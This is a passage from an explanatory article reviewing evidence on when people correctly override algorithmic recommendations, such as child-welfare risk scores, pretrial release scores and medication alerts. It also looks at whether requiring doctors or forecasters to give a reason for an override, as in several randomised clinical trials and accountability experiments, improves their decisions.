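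Neither study can measure how many clots doctors missed by accepting advice not to scan, because neither percentage includes those cases. Researchers who study courts have the same problem, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Child-abuse calls and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether people could tell good advice from bad. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the program labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's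 approval.

For a time, the program wrongly read some records as zero, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data, which also covered the period before the program, included 11,802 calls on which workers had a free choice.

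Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the program displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those where that label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

The later investigations support the workers' choices. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% for other calls in the same range. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. However, opening a case is another human judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

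De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers heard the calls and could look up the records behind the score, so they could still find a family's history when the program missed it. They had also learned to screen calls before the program existed, and staff hired later might depend on it more. How much the supervisors contributed is unclear, because the study could not separate workers who recognised a false alarm from supervisors who turned down weak requests to ignore a correct alarm.

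### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them performed worse than it would have alone, and the other 10% performed better.

An earlier version by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) describes the method in detail. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

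A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they prefer to release more people, which says nothing about their skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest scores instead. In simplified notation, the effect of judge *j*'s discretion is

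Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₐ,

where *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and *M*ₐ is the estimated rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. A positive result means that the judge's overrides increased misconduct.

Some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved is unknown. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate this by comparing judges. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was close to the rate for everyone below that score. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the rate if everyone had been released.

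On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of them made overrides no better than random. The results were similar for missed court dates alone and for new arrests alone, so the judges do not seem to have been accepting more of one kind of misconduct to reduce the other.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

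The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that their release rate for other defendants was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges showed no such drop.

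*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election overrode recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much less often just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed.

Other research is more favourable to judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence and conclude that little of it shows when overrides improve decisions. They describe the first randomised field trial of a pretrial score, in which judges followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. Access to the score made no significant difference to judges' errors in predicting reoffending. One analysis found that the score recommended cash bail too often and was less accurate than judges working without it. How good an override looks therefore depends partly on which algorithm the judge overrules.

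Employers have a similar problem when managers overrule hiring tests. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who overrode the tests more often ended up with worse hires overall. If those managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their extra exceptions should have produced better hires. A few of the exceptions could still have been good ones among many bad ones.

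### Why some overrides succeed

The difference between these settings is partly due to how often the advice is wrong. If about nine alerts in ten are irrelevant, even a random override will usually be harmless, whereas a random departure from a fairly accurate risk score will usually make the decision worse. A hospital can therefore have a high rate of appropriate overrides and a court a low one, even if the doctors and judges are equally careful.

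The person also needs information that the software lacks or has misread, and must use it well. The Allegheny staff could find the missing records. The judges had extra information too, but most used it badly. They usually decided from the written report before a hearing that seldom lasted five minutes, and they had little chance to test a first impression. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish case-specific facts that help a prediction from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. A judge who overrules a score because of either may feel equally sure of having seen something the software missed.

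De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnostic tasks, which have a true answer that a person could in principle discover, with predictions about what someone will do, where even the best forecaster makes mistakes. Medication alerts include something close to both. A doctor can tell at once that two strengths of warfarin are parts of the same dose, or that a patient took a drug safely last year. Judging whether a sedative will cause an older patient to fall next month is much harder, and the doctor may never learn the answer. This difference would help explain why reviewers approved of nearly all overrides of alerts about duplicates and allergies but few of those about age.

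Whether overrides look right also depends on the standard used to judge them. Reviewers usually ask whether a doctor's decision was reasonable under a set of criteria, while the bail study tests whether judges got better results than the algorithm. Doctors can look as bad as judges by that tougher standard. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That study found that differences in how much patients benefited did not justify most departures from medical guidelines, and that many physicians did no better than random. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

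## Whether having to give a reason changes the decision

If having to give a reason deters some doctors from overriding, they will cancel their orders instead, and the log will contain no record of an override. The best way to measure this effect is to randomly require some doctors to give reasons and compare them with the rest.

Most of the trials below took place in US primary care and tested accountable justification, or something close to it. The researchers usually randomised whole clinics because doctors in the same clinic can influence one another.

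### Antibiotics for colds and bronchitis

A trial that later researchers have built on took place at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. It concerned adults with colds, acute bronchitis or influenza, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines. The researchers then assigned them to none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

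- accountable justification for each antibiotic prescription
- "suggested alternatives", a screen offering treatments other than antibiotics
- "peer comparison", a monthly email comparing the clinician's prescribing rate with those of the lowest prescribers

In the practices with accountable justification, the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. In the control practices, which had none of the three measures, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. The effect of the prompt is the difference between the two changes:

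(5.2 − 23.2) − (13.1 − 24.1) = −18.0 + 11.0 = −7.0 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 2.9 to 9.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But about three-fifths of the 18-point fall also happened in practices without a prompt.

This design separates the effect of the prompt from the effects of the education and the other two measures, but it can't separate the effect of writing a reason from that of the rest of the alert. In the same research group's pilot, described in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), the alert combined the request for accountable justification with a summary of the guideline for the patient's diagnosis. A doctor who cancelled the prescription might have been responding to the guideline, the effort of writing, or the thought of colleagues reading the answer.

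The suggested alternatives provide a rough check, because they also appeared on the screen but asked for no reason. Prescribing fell by an estimated 5.0 points more with them than in the control practices, with an interval from a 7.8-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase. Peer comparison, which involved no prompt, reduced it by 5.2 points. All three intervals overlap, so the trial gives good evidence that accountable justification works better than nothing, but little evidence that it works better than the other two interventions.

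The pilot, in which half of 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic had to justify prescribing antibiotics, had a less encouraging result. The odds ratio for inappropriate prescribing was 0.98, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The confidence interval, 0.42 to 2.29, was wide enough to include either a large decrease or a large increase.

Prescribing in the pilot fell steeply, from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, regardless of what the clinicians had to do. Even the four clinicians who were assigned no measures went from 7 prescriptions in 57 visits to 5 in 136. Among ten colleagues in the same practice who were not in the trial, prescribing fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. The participants had completed a lesson on the guidelines, received up to $300 a month, and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. Persell and colleagues suggest that this attention changed their behaviour,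 leaving few inappropriate prescriptions for the prompt to prevent.

The pilot is therefore weak evidence against justification prompts, but it does show how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. A clinic that gave everyone the prompt that year could have attributed a fall of almost 20 points to it.

In Boston and Los Angeles, the researchers kept collecting data for a year after ending the measures. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the rates at the start and end of that year, which included 7,489 visits.

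| Group | Prescribing rate when the measures stopped | Rate a year later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The follow-up's starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones, probably because it used its own statistical model. The gap between the justification group and the controls shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, partly because the controls continued to improve, and was no longer statistically significant. Only the peer comparison group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls.

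The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared. If clinicians had learned something new from explaining their prescriptions, or had formed a new habit, they should have kept more of the improvement. The rebound suggests that the prompts worked mainly as a reminder or an obstacle, and that an organisation would have to keep them on to retain the benefit.

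### Tests and diabetes treatment in older patients

In 2024, Persell, Petito and colleagues reported a larger trial, BEAGLE, in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*. It ran from September 2020 to February 2022 and included 371 clinicians at 60 practices in one Chicago-area health system. All clinicians received a short online lesson, and those at half of the practices also received alerts.

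The alerts targeted three practices. The first was prostate-specific antigen (PSA) testing, a blood test for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over who had never had the disease. The second was urine testing without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over. The third was overly strict diabetes treatment, which can push blood sugar dangerously low, in patients aged 75 or over.

The alerts for the two kinds of test asked for accountable justification, but they also described possible harms and what other doctors did. The PSA alert, for example, told doctors that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered the test in such men.

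After 18 months, the annual rate of PSA testing was 8.7 per 100 patients lower in the alert group than it would have been if the group had followed the same trend as the controls. In the statistical model, most of this difference came from a rise of 8.2 in the control group's rate, while the alert group's rate fell by only 0.4. The unadjusted rates show a larger fall in the alert group, from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100, and a rise from 28.2 to 32.4 among the controls. The alert seems mainly to have prevented an increase, and the article does not explain why testing rose in the control group.

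The urine result, a relative reduction of 5.5 per 100, is harder to interpret. Among women who had a urine test, the researchers counted those with no diagnosis code that could explain it. A doctor could therefore improve the figure by ordering fewer unnecessary tests or by recording the symptom that prompted the test. An alert that asks for a reason might well encourage doctors to record one. Among all older women, including those who had no test, the number having a urinalysis fell by only 1.0 per 100 relative to the controls. Persell and colleagues take this as some evidence that part of the improvement came from less testing.

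The diabetes alert had the warnings about harm and the advice on good practice, but did not ask for a reason. Overtreatment fell by 1.4 per 100 relative to the controls, a much smaller drop than for either kind of test. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the missing justification prompt, because the researchers did not randomly choose which of the three targets would get one, and the decisions themselves were very different. A doctor can avoid an unnecessary PSA test by doing nothing, but to reduce diabetes treatment, the doctor has to change a prescription the patient is used to, and then wait for a new blood test to show the effect. The researchers also measured overtreatment from each patient's latest result, which could be up to two years old.

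Other studies of PSA alerts had mixed results. Persell and colleagues cite a trial by Ho and colleagues in which similar pop-up alerts did not significantly reduce overuse. Those alerts only stated the recommendations, without asking for a reason or describing what the doctor's colleagues did. But in a non-randomised study at the VA in Los Angeles, a simple recommendation against PSA screening reduced testing in men aged 75 or over. Doctors may sometimes need more than a plain recommendation, but these studies don't show that they need to be asked for a written reason.

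The researchers again collected data for a year after the alerts stopped. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), PSA testing rose in the practices that had lost the alert but not in the control practices. The small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared, but the lower rate of unexplained urine tests lasted through the year.

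The PSA result resembles the rebound in antibiotic prescribing. The urine result may have lasted because doctors had changed how they decided, or because they had learned to record a symptom with each test, which would improve the records without changing any patient's care. Lucia Petito and her colleagues, who ran the follow-up, recommend leaving such alerts on, or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue.

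### Opioids for new pain

In the previous trials, doctors who were not prompted for a reason also saw no alert when they placed an order. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid*, gave everyone the alert, which let them test more directly what asking for a reason adds.

The trial covered 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah and 22,616 patients who had new pain from an injury, a headache or a similar problem and had not received an opioid in the previous year. When a doctor entered an opioid prescription, an alert displayed a short checklist of safety advice and a link for ordering other treatments. Doctors in the control practices saw only this alert. Doctors in the other practices also received monthly comparison emails, a justification prompt similar to the one Meeker and colleagues had used in Boston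 and Los Angeles, or both.

Doctors prescribed an opioid at 4.2% of first visits in the control practices and 3.6% in those with the justification prompt alone. The rate was 2.6% with the emails alone and 1.9% with both. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio for justification was 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.18. The best estimate is therefore that justification lowered the odds of a prescription by about a quarter, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about half or a small increase.

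One explanation for the uncertain result is that doctors were already prescribing few opioids. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20% to 17.5% of visits, but the rate across all groups was 3.1%, or 703 patients. State agencies, insurers and the health systems were discouraging opioids at the time. Rates also ranged from zero to 9.5% between practices, and there were only 12 practices in each group. Before adjusting for differences between practices and health systems, the effect of justification was statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 0.79. The adjusted estimate was slightly stronger but much less certain.

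Another possible explanation is that the prompt was weaker than in the other trials. Doctors knew that their reasons would be visible in the record, but the researchers inserted no notice when a doctor left the field blank, because groups overseeing the hospitals' software had asked them not to.

The shortage of prescriptions fits the figures better. Either a useless prompt or a moderately effective one could have produced an odds ratio of 0.74 by chance. The missing notice may still have reduced the effect, but testing that would require a trial that gave some practices the prompt with the notice and others the same prompt without it.

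The article reports that doctors saw the alert 447 times and went ahead with the prescription in 394 cases (88%), yet 703 patients received an opioid. If the alert did not appear for many of those prescriptions, the trial would have underestimated the effect of a working prompt. The 88% rate also suggests that the alert came late. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that most doctors had already considered other treatments and decided before entering the order.

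The comparison emails had a statistically significant effect, with an odds ratio of 0.60 and an interval from 0.38 to 0.96. But the practices assigned to receive them were already prescribing less before the first emails went out in May 2019. The odds ratio was 0.60 before then and 0.59 afterwards. Doctors may have become more careful because they knew the emails were coming, or these practices may have prescribed fewer opioids from the start. The researchers could not check because the data from before the trial were incomplete or inaccurate. The evidence that the emails work better than justification is therefore weaker than the researchers concluded.

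### Newer trials that combine prompts

A later opioid trial, AESOPS-1, was less suited to isolating the effect of having to give a reason, because its alerts combined accountable justification with preset choices and commitments made in advance, while the control clinicians received only an online lesson. Syfrah (2020), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists 555 participants, random assignment by clinic, and a completion date of August 2023. The main measure was the total amount of opioids each clinician prescribed per week.

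*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that adds reason prompts to a machine-learning program's risk predictions. Every week, the program estimates each eligible patient's chance of an opioid overdose in the next three months. It flags patients whose predicted risk is above the cutoff for the top 7.5% of patients in the data used to develop the program. The doctor can open a document that explains how the program works and how often it is wrong.

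The researchers randomly divided 181 primary care practices in the Pittsburgh-based UPMC health system into three groups. Doctors in the first group get no flag, and those in the second see a flag that does not interrupt them. Doctors in the third see the flag and get two kinds of prompt. One offers to order naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with "order" already selected. The other asks for a reason when the doctor starts an opioid, prescribes a high dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that makes an overdose more likely.

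If the doctor types a reason, the justification alert is turned off for that patient for three months, whereas a dismissed alert returns at the next visit where the same situation arises. Doctors therefore don't have to repeat a good explanation at every visit, but they can also avoid the alert by typing a few meaningless words. The researchers measure the main outcome after four months, so a single entry could turn off an alert for most of that time.

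The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3, with one point each for having a naloxone prescription, avoiding a high opioid dose, and not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed the flag and prompts together would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%. They expected much smaller gains on the other two points, from 90% to 92.7% and from 94% to 95.3%. Most of the expected improvement therefore comes from the naloxone prompt, which does not ask for a justification.

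A better overall score would thus be weak evidence that asking for reasons works. The separate figures for high doses and drug combinations will be more useful, especially for comparing the group with the flag alone to the group with the flag and prompts. The researchers enrolled 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expect results by mid-2027.

The protocol cites three references for its claim that justification prompts have reduced opioid prescribing in earlier studies, but those references concern a different kind of prompt, used for flu vaccination and cancer screening. It does not cite the opioid trial by Kraemer and colleagues, which found no significant effect of justification, even though Walid Gellad, the protocol's first author, co-authored that trial.

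### Passwords and hard stops

A hospital can also make overrides harder without asking for a better explanation. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug-drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital where doctors had to enter a password to override a drug interaction alert. The doctors still overrode about two-thirds of the alerts.

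That is lower than the 91% at the ten US sites that Wright and colleagues examined, but the Japanese alerts covered only serious interactions, which doctors might have overridden less often anyway. The study had no comparison group without passwords, so the password's effect is unknown. Entering a password slows the doctor down and identifies who made the decision, but the doctor can do it without thinking about the patient.

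Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger barrier in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction*. The alert was for prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the near-hard stop or to usual practice. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

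The success rate by that measure was 57% with the barrier, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

This is a much bigger change in behaviour than any justification prompt has produced, although the trials measured different decisions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The delays show the drawback of enforcing a rule that is usually right but has exceptions. A text box would have let the doctors explain and continue at once, but it would also have let through doctors with a poor explanation. This leniency partly accounts for both the safety and the weakness of a reason requirement.

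### Fewer orders and better decisions

The justification trials mostly counted prescriptions and tests, and a lower count does not prove better judgement. The count would fall whether a doctor responded to the prompt by cancelling the orders that patients didn't need or the ones that would take longest to explain.

How serious this problem is depends on what the researchers counted. The antibiotic trial in Boston and Los Angeles was limited to illnesses for which antibiotics are inappropriate and excluded patients with certain other conditions or infections, so fewer prescriptions probably do mean better care. In BEAGLE, the researchers did not separate routine PSA screening from tests for men with symptoms, so the reduction could include some useful tests. Opioids are rarely the right choice for the kinds of pain that Kraemer and colleagues studied, but some patients do need them, and a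 doctor who undertreated someone's severe pain would have improved the main result. The trial tracked long-term opioid use and combinations with benzodiazepines, but not whether patients' pain improved.

Doctors might also avoid a prompt by changing the diagnosis. For example, a doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold could record the cold as a sinus infection. The recorded rate of inappropriate prescribing would then fall even though the patient received the same drug. In the Chicago antibiotic pilot, Persell and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Avoidance should have lowered the share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that did not justify antibiotics, but that share rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%. Kraemer's team could not test whether doctors changed their diagnoses to avoid the opioid alert.

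The researchers also checked whether going without antibiotics harmed patients in the pilot. They found 18 cases in which a patient who had not received an antibiotic returned within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. A physician who did not know which measures each doctor had been assigned judged that an antibiotic might have helped in eight of these cases. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. With so few cases, though, the pilot could easily have missed a small increase in risk.

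In BEAGLE, emergency and hospital visits for urinary infections or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did not rise significantly more in the alert group than among the controls. But the researchers found a possible harm among patients with diabetes whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled. The share who later had poorly controlled diabetes rose from 1.0% to 2.8% in the alert group and fell from 2.5% to 1.6% among the controls. The adjusted difference was 0.47 per 100 patients, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.20. This shows that a successful effort to reduce overtreatment can leave some patients with too little treatment, but it is not evidence that justification prompts cause harm, because the diabetes alert did not ask for a reason.

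For PSA testing, the follow-up was too short to detect the most important possible harm. Persell and colleagues expect any bad effects of testing fewer men to take many years to appear.

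## Why an audience and its timing matter

The clinical trials could not show how much of a justification prompt's effect comes from expecting someone to read the answer. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments since the 1970s on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. These experiments suggest that an audience can make people think harder, but can also make them adopt the audience's opinion or defend a choice they have already made.

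*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces errors of judgement, makes no difference, or makes them worse. According to the summary of that review in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), accountability usually helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought.

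Beck (2017) interviewed Philip Tetlock about the review for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* and reported that people think more openly if they believe the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. If they feel the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views more strongly or stop trying. Tetlock concluded that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

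### Before and after taking a position

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that produced both the helpful and the unhelpful reactions. Its 325 participants gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. The researchers promised some of them anonymity and told the others they would justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They described this other participant as liberal, as conservative, or not at all.

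The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on a set of scales, while others marked the scales first. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

Scorers rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that killing is barbaric scored 1. One who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores required some explanation of how the considerations fit together.

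| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views made people's thoughts more complex if they wrote them down before taking a position, and simpler if they wrote them down afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues call the first reaction pre-emptive self-criticism, in which people who cannot guess what the audience wants to hear try to anticipate its objections. In the second, defensive bolstering, people look for reasons why they were right. Taking a position did not cause the difference by itself, because participants with no audience wrote thoughts of similar complexity in either order.

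Participants who knew the audience's views tended to move towards them. On a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal, the average position was 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 with a liberal one and 4.37 with a conservative one. This conformity appeared only among participants who wrote down their thoughts first, although the researchers had expected it to be almost automatic. These participants seem to have persuaded themselves of the audience's view by imagining how the audience would argue.

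These effects are fairly small. Even the highest average, 2.05, is below the score for recognising two sides of an issue. Complexity is also different from accuracy, and questions such as the death penalty have no correct answer. But Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountability reduced known errors in judgment, including overconfidence and giving too much weight to first impressions.

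Participants in the experiment who took a position first wrote simpler, more one-sided notes, but the researchers did not measure what those participants had thought before committing. A one-sided note written in an override log after a decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision was careless. A doctor may have considered the risk of bleeding at length and then typed only the argument for the antibiotic.

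### Explaining the method or answering for the result

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared *process accountability*, in which people expect to explain how they reached a judgement, with *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for how it turns out. Process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgements, meaning events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) includes this work in its review of the field.

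Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability stresses people so much that their thinking becomes rigid. It also requires them to be accurate without giving them guidance on how. People who expect questions about their method have a reason to examine it, and they can feel safe as long as it is defensible.

Patil and colleagues doubt that this advantage would hold in ordinary workplaces. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know which methods their evaluators preferred, while people under outcome accountability often knew the standard. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of process accountability with the effect of an audience whose views are unknown. The process groups also usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel respected, whereas some outcome groups were only offered bonuses. In an organisation with established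 procedures, staff can satisfy a process review by following those procedures, even bad ones.

*Do the Right Thing* gives some support to this worry. It describes an experiment in which real account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies attended a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

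The effect of accountability also depends on the type of task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people combined several pieces of information into one judgement. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when each piece counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. The decision about warfarin and an antibiotic seems closer to the second type, because the danger depends on the warfarin dose, the patient's health and how soon someone can test the blood.

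*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann et al., 2017) found that people who had to justify their judgements became less confident but no more accurate, and did not change their strategies.

### Answering for the use of an automated aid

Unlike those experiments, a simulated flight task that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gave some participants a machine to disagree with. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and several gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

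Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They should also have overridden the six wrong instructions, but they followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid raised the students' average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100. On average, the students estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A general warning that automation makes mistakes may therefore do little for someone who already believes it but does not check the gauges at the right moment.

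In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would help. They made students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability and automation, including this one. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

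Both studies support holding people accountable for how they use automation, but neither tested requiring a reason for an override. Students who were held accountable for their accuracy had as much cause to worry about following a wrong instruction as about ignoring a correct one, whereas most reason fields apply only when someone ignores an instruction.

Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may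 be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Making pilots accountable may have added little because they already expect to answer for their flying, and the same could be true of doctors.

Wilkins examined whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score. Accountability may therefore have changed how people played without making the pair more successful. With so few players and eleven measures, some of the differences could be due to chance.

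Another problem is that participants in studies of AI advice may have nobody to answer to. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI help. They warn that money can become the workers' main motive, instead of the stakes the task is meant to represent. Adding a reason field to such a study might show how people respond to extra typing, but not how they respond to a colleague who will read the answer.

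*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, compares managers' decisions about running a business with their decisions about what to report to others. Managers who report to an audience may consider how much that audience will value an algorithm's advice, as well as how accurate the advice is. The paper points out that anticipating someone else's preferences can make a decision worse. An accountable person may then follow a poor recommendation because it is easy to defend.

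### A reason for changing a forecast

The closest laboratory test of an override reason comes from business forecasting, where companies often let staff change their software's forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four companies and found that forecasters at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the software's forecasts. At a retailer, four forecasters adjusted only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to handle each week. The article's 75% average probably leaves out the retailer, since including it would mean that the other two companies adjusted practically every forecast.

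Some changes to a statistical forecast are sensible. The forecast extends the pattern of past sales, so it may not account for a promotion planned for next month. But people also change reliable forecasts unnecessarily. When a special event does call for a change, they often ignore the statistical forecast, although it would be a good starting point.

Goodwin tested three remedies in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). The first kept the statistical forecast unless the person explicitly asked to change it. The second required the person to record a reason for the change. The third had the person enter an adjustment, such as "add 200", instead of a new forecast. The first two led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The third was less successful.

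Requiring a reason could reduce needless changes simply by discouraging all changes, including useful ones. The improvement in accuracy suggests that any loss of useful changes was too small to cancel the benefit. Some loss is still possible, because a forecaster who left many reliable forecasts alone could have missed a few important events and still been more accurate overall.

It is also unclear how much the reason itself contributed. Forecasts also improved when forecasters had to request a change explicitly but did not have to explain it. Requiring a recorded reason may work partly in the same way, by making it easiest to keep the statistical forecast and slightly harder to change it.

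This helps when the forecast is usually right, as it tends to be for products with regular sales. It would help less with the medication alerts that doctors usually override correctly, where an extra step would mainly slow down good decisions.

### How an ordinary reason field compares

Most reason fields meet few of the conditions under which accountability improves thinking. They usually appear after the person has made a choice. The doctor treating the patient on warfarin has already picked the antibiotic. The 1989 experiment suggests that the doctor will then look for arguments in favour of the order, such as "benefit outweighs risk".

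The match is not perfect. Tetlock told Beck that people defend themselves most when they have to answer for something they cannot undo, but the doctor can still cancel an unsigned order before the patient takes a dose.

A doctor who has seen the alert many times also expects the question. That expectation could influence the choice of drug before the doctor opens the order form, but it would not necessarily make the written reason more balanced. Participants in the 1989 experiment knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, and those who took a position first still wrote simpler thoughts than people with no audience.

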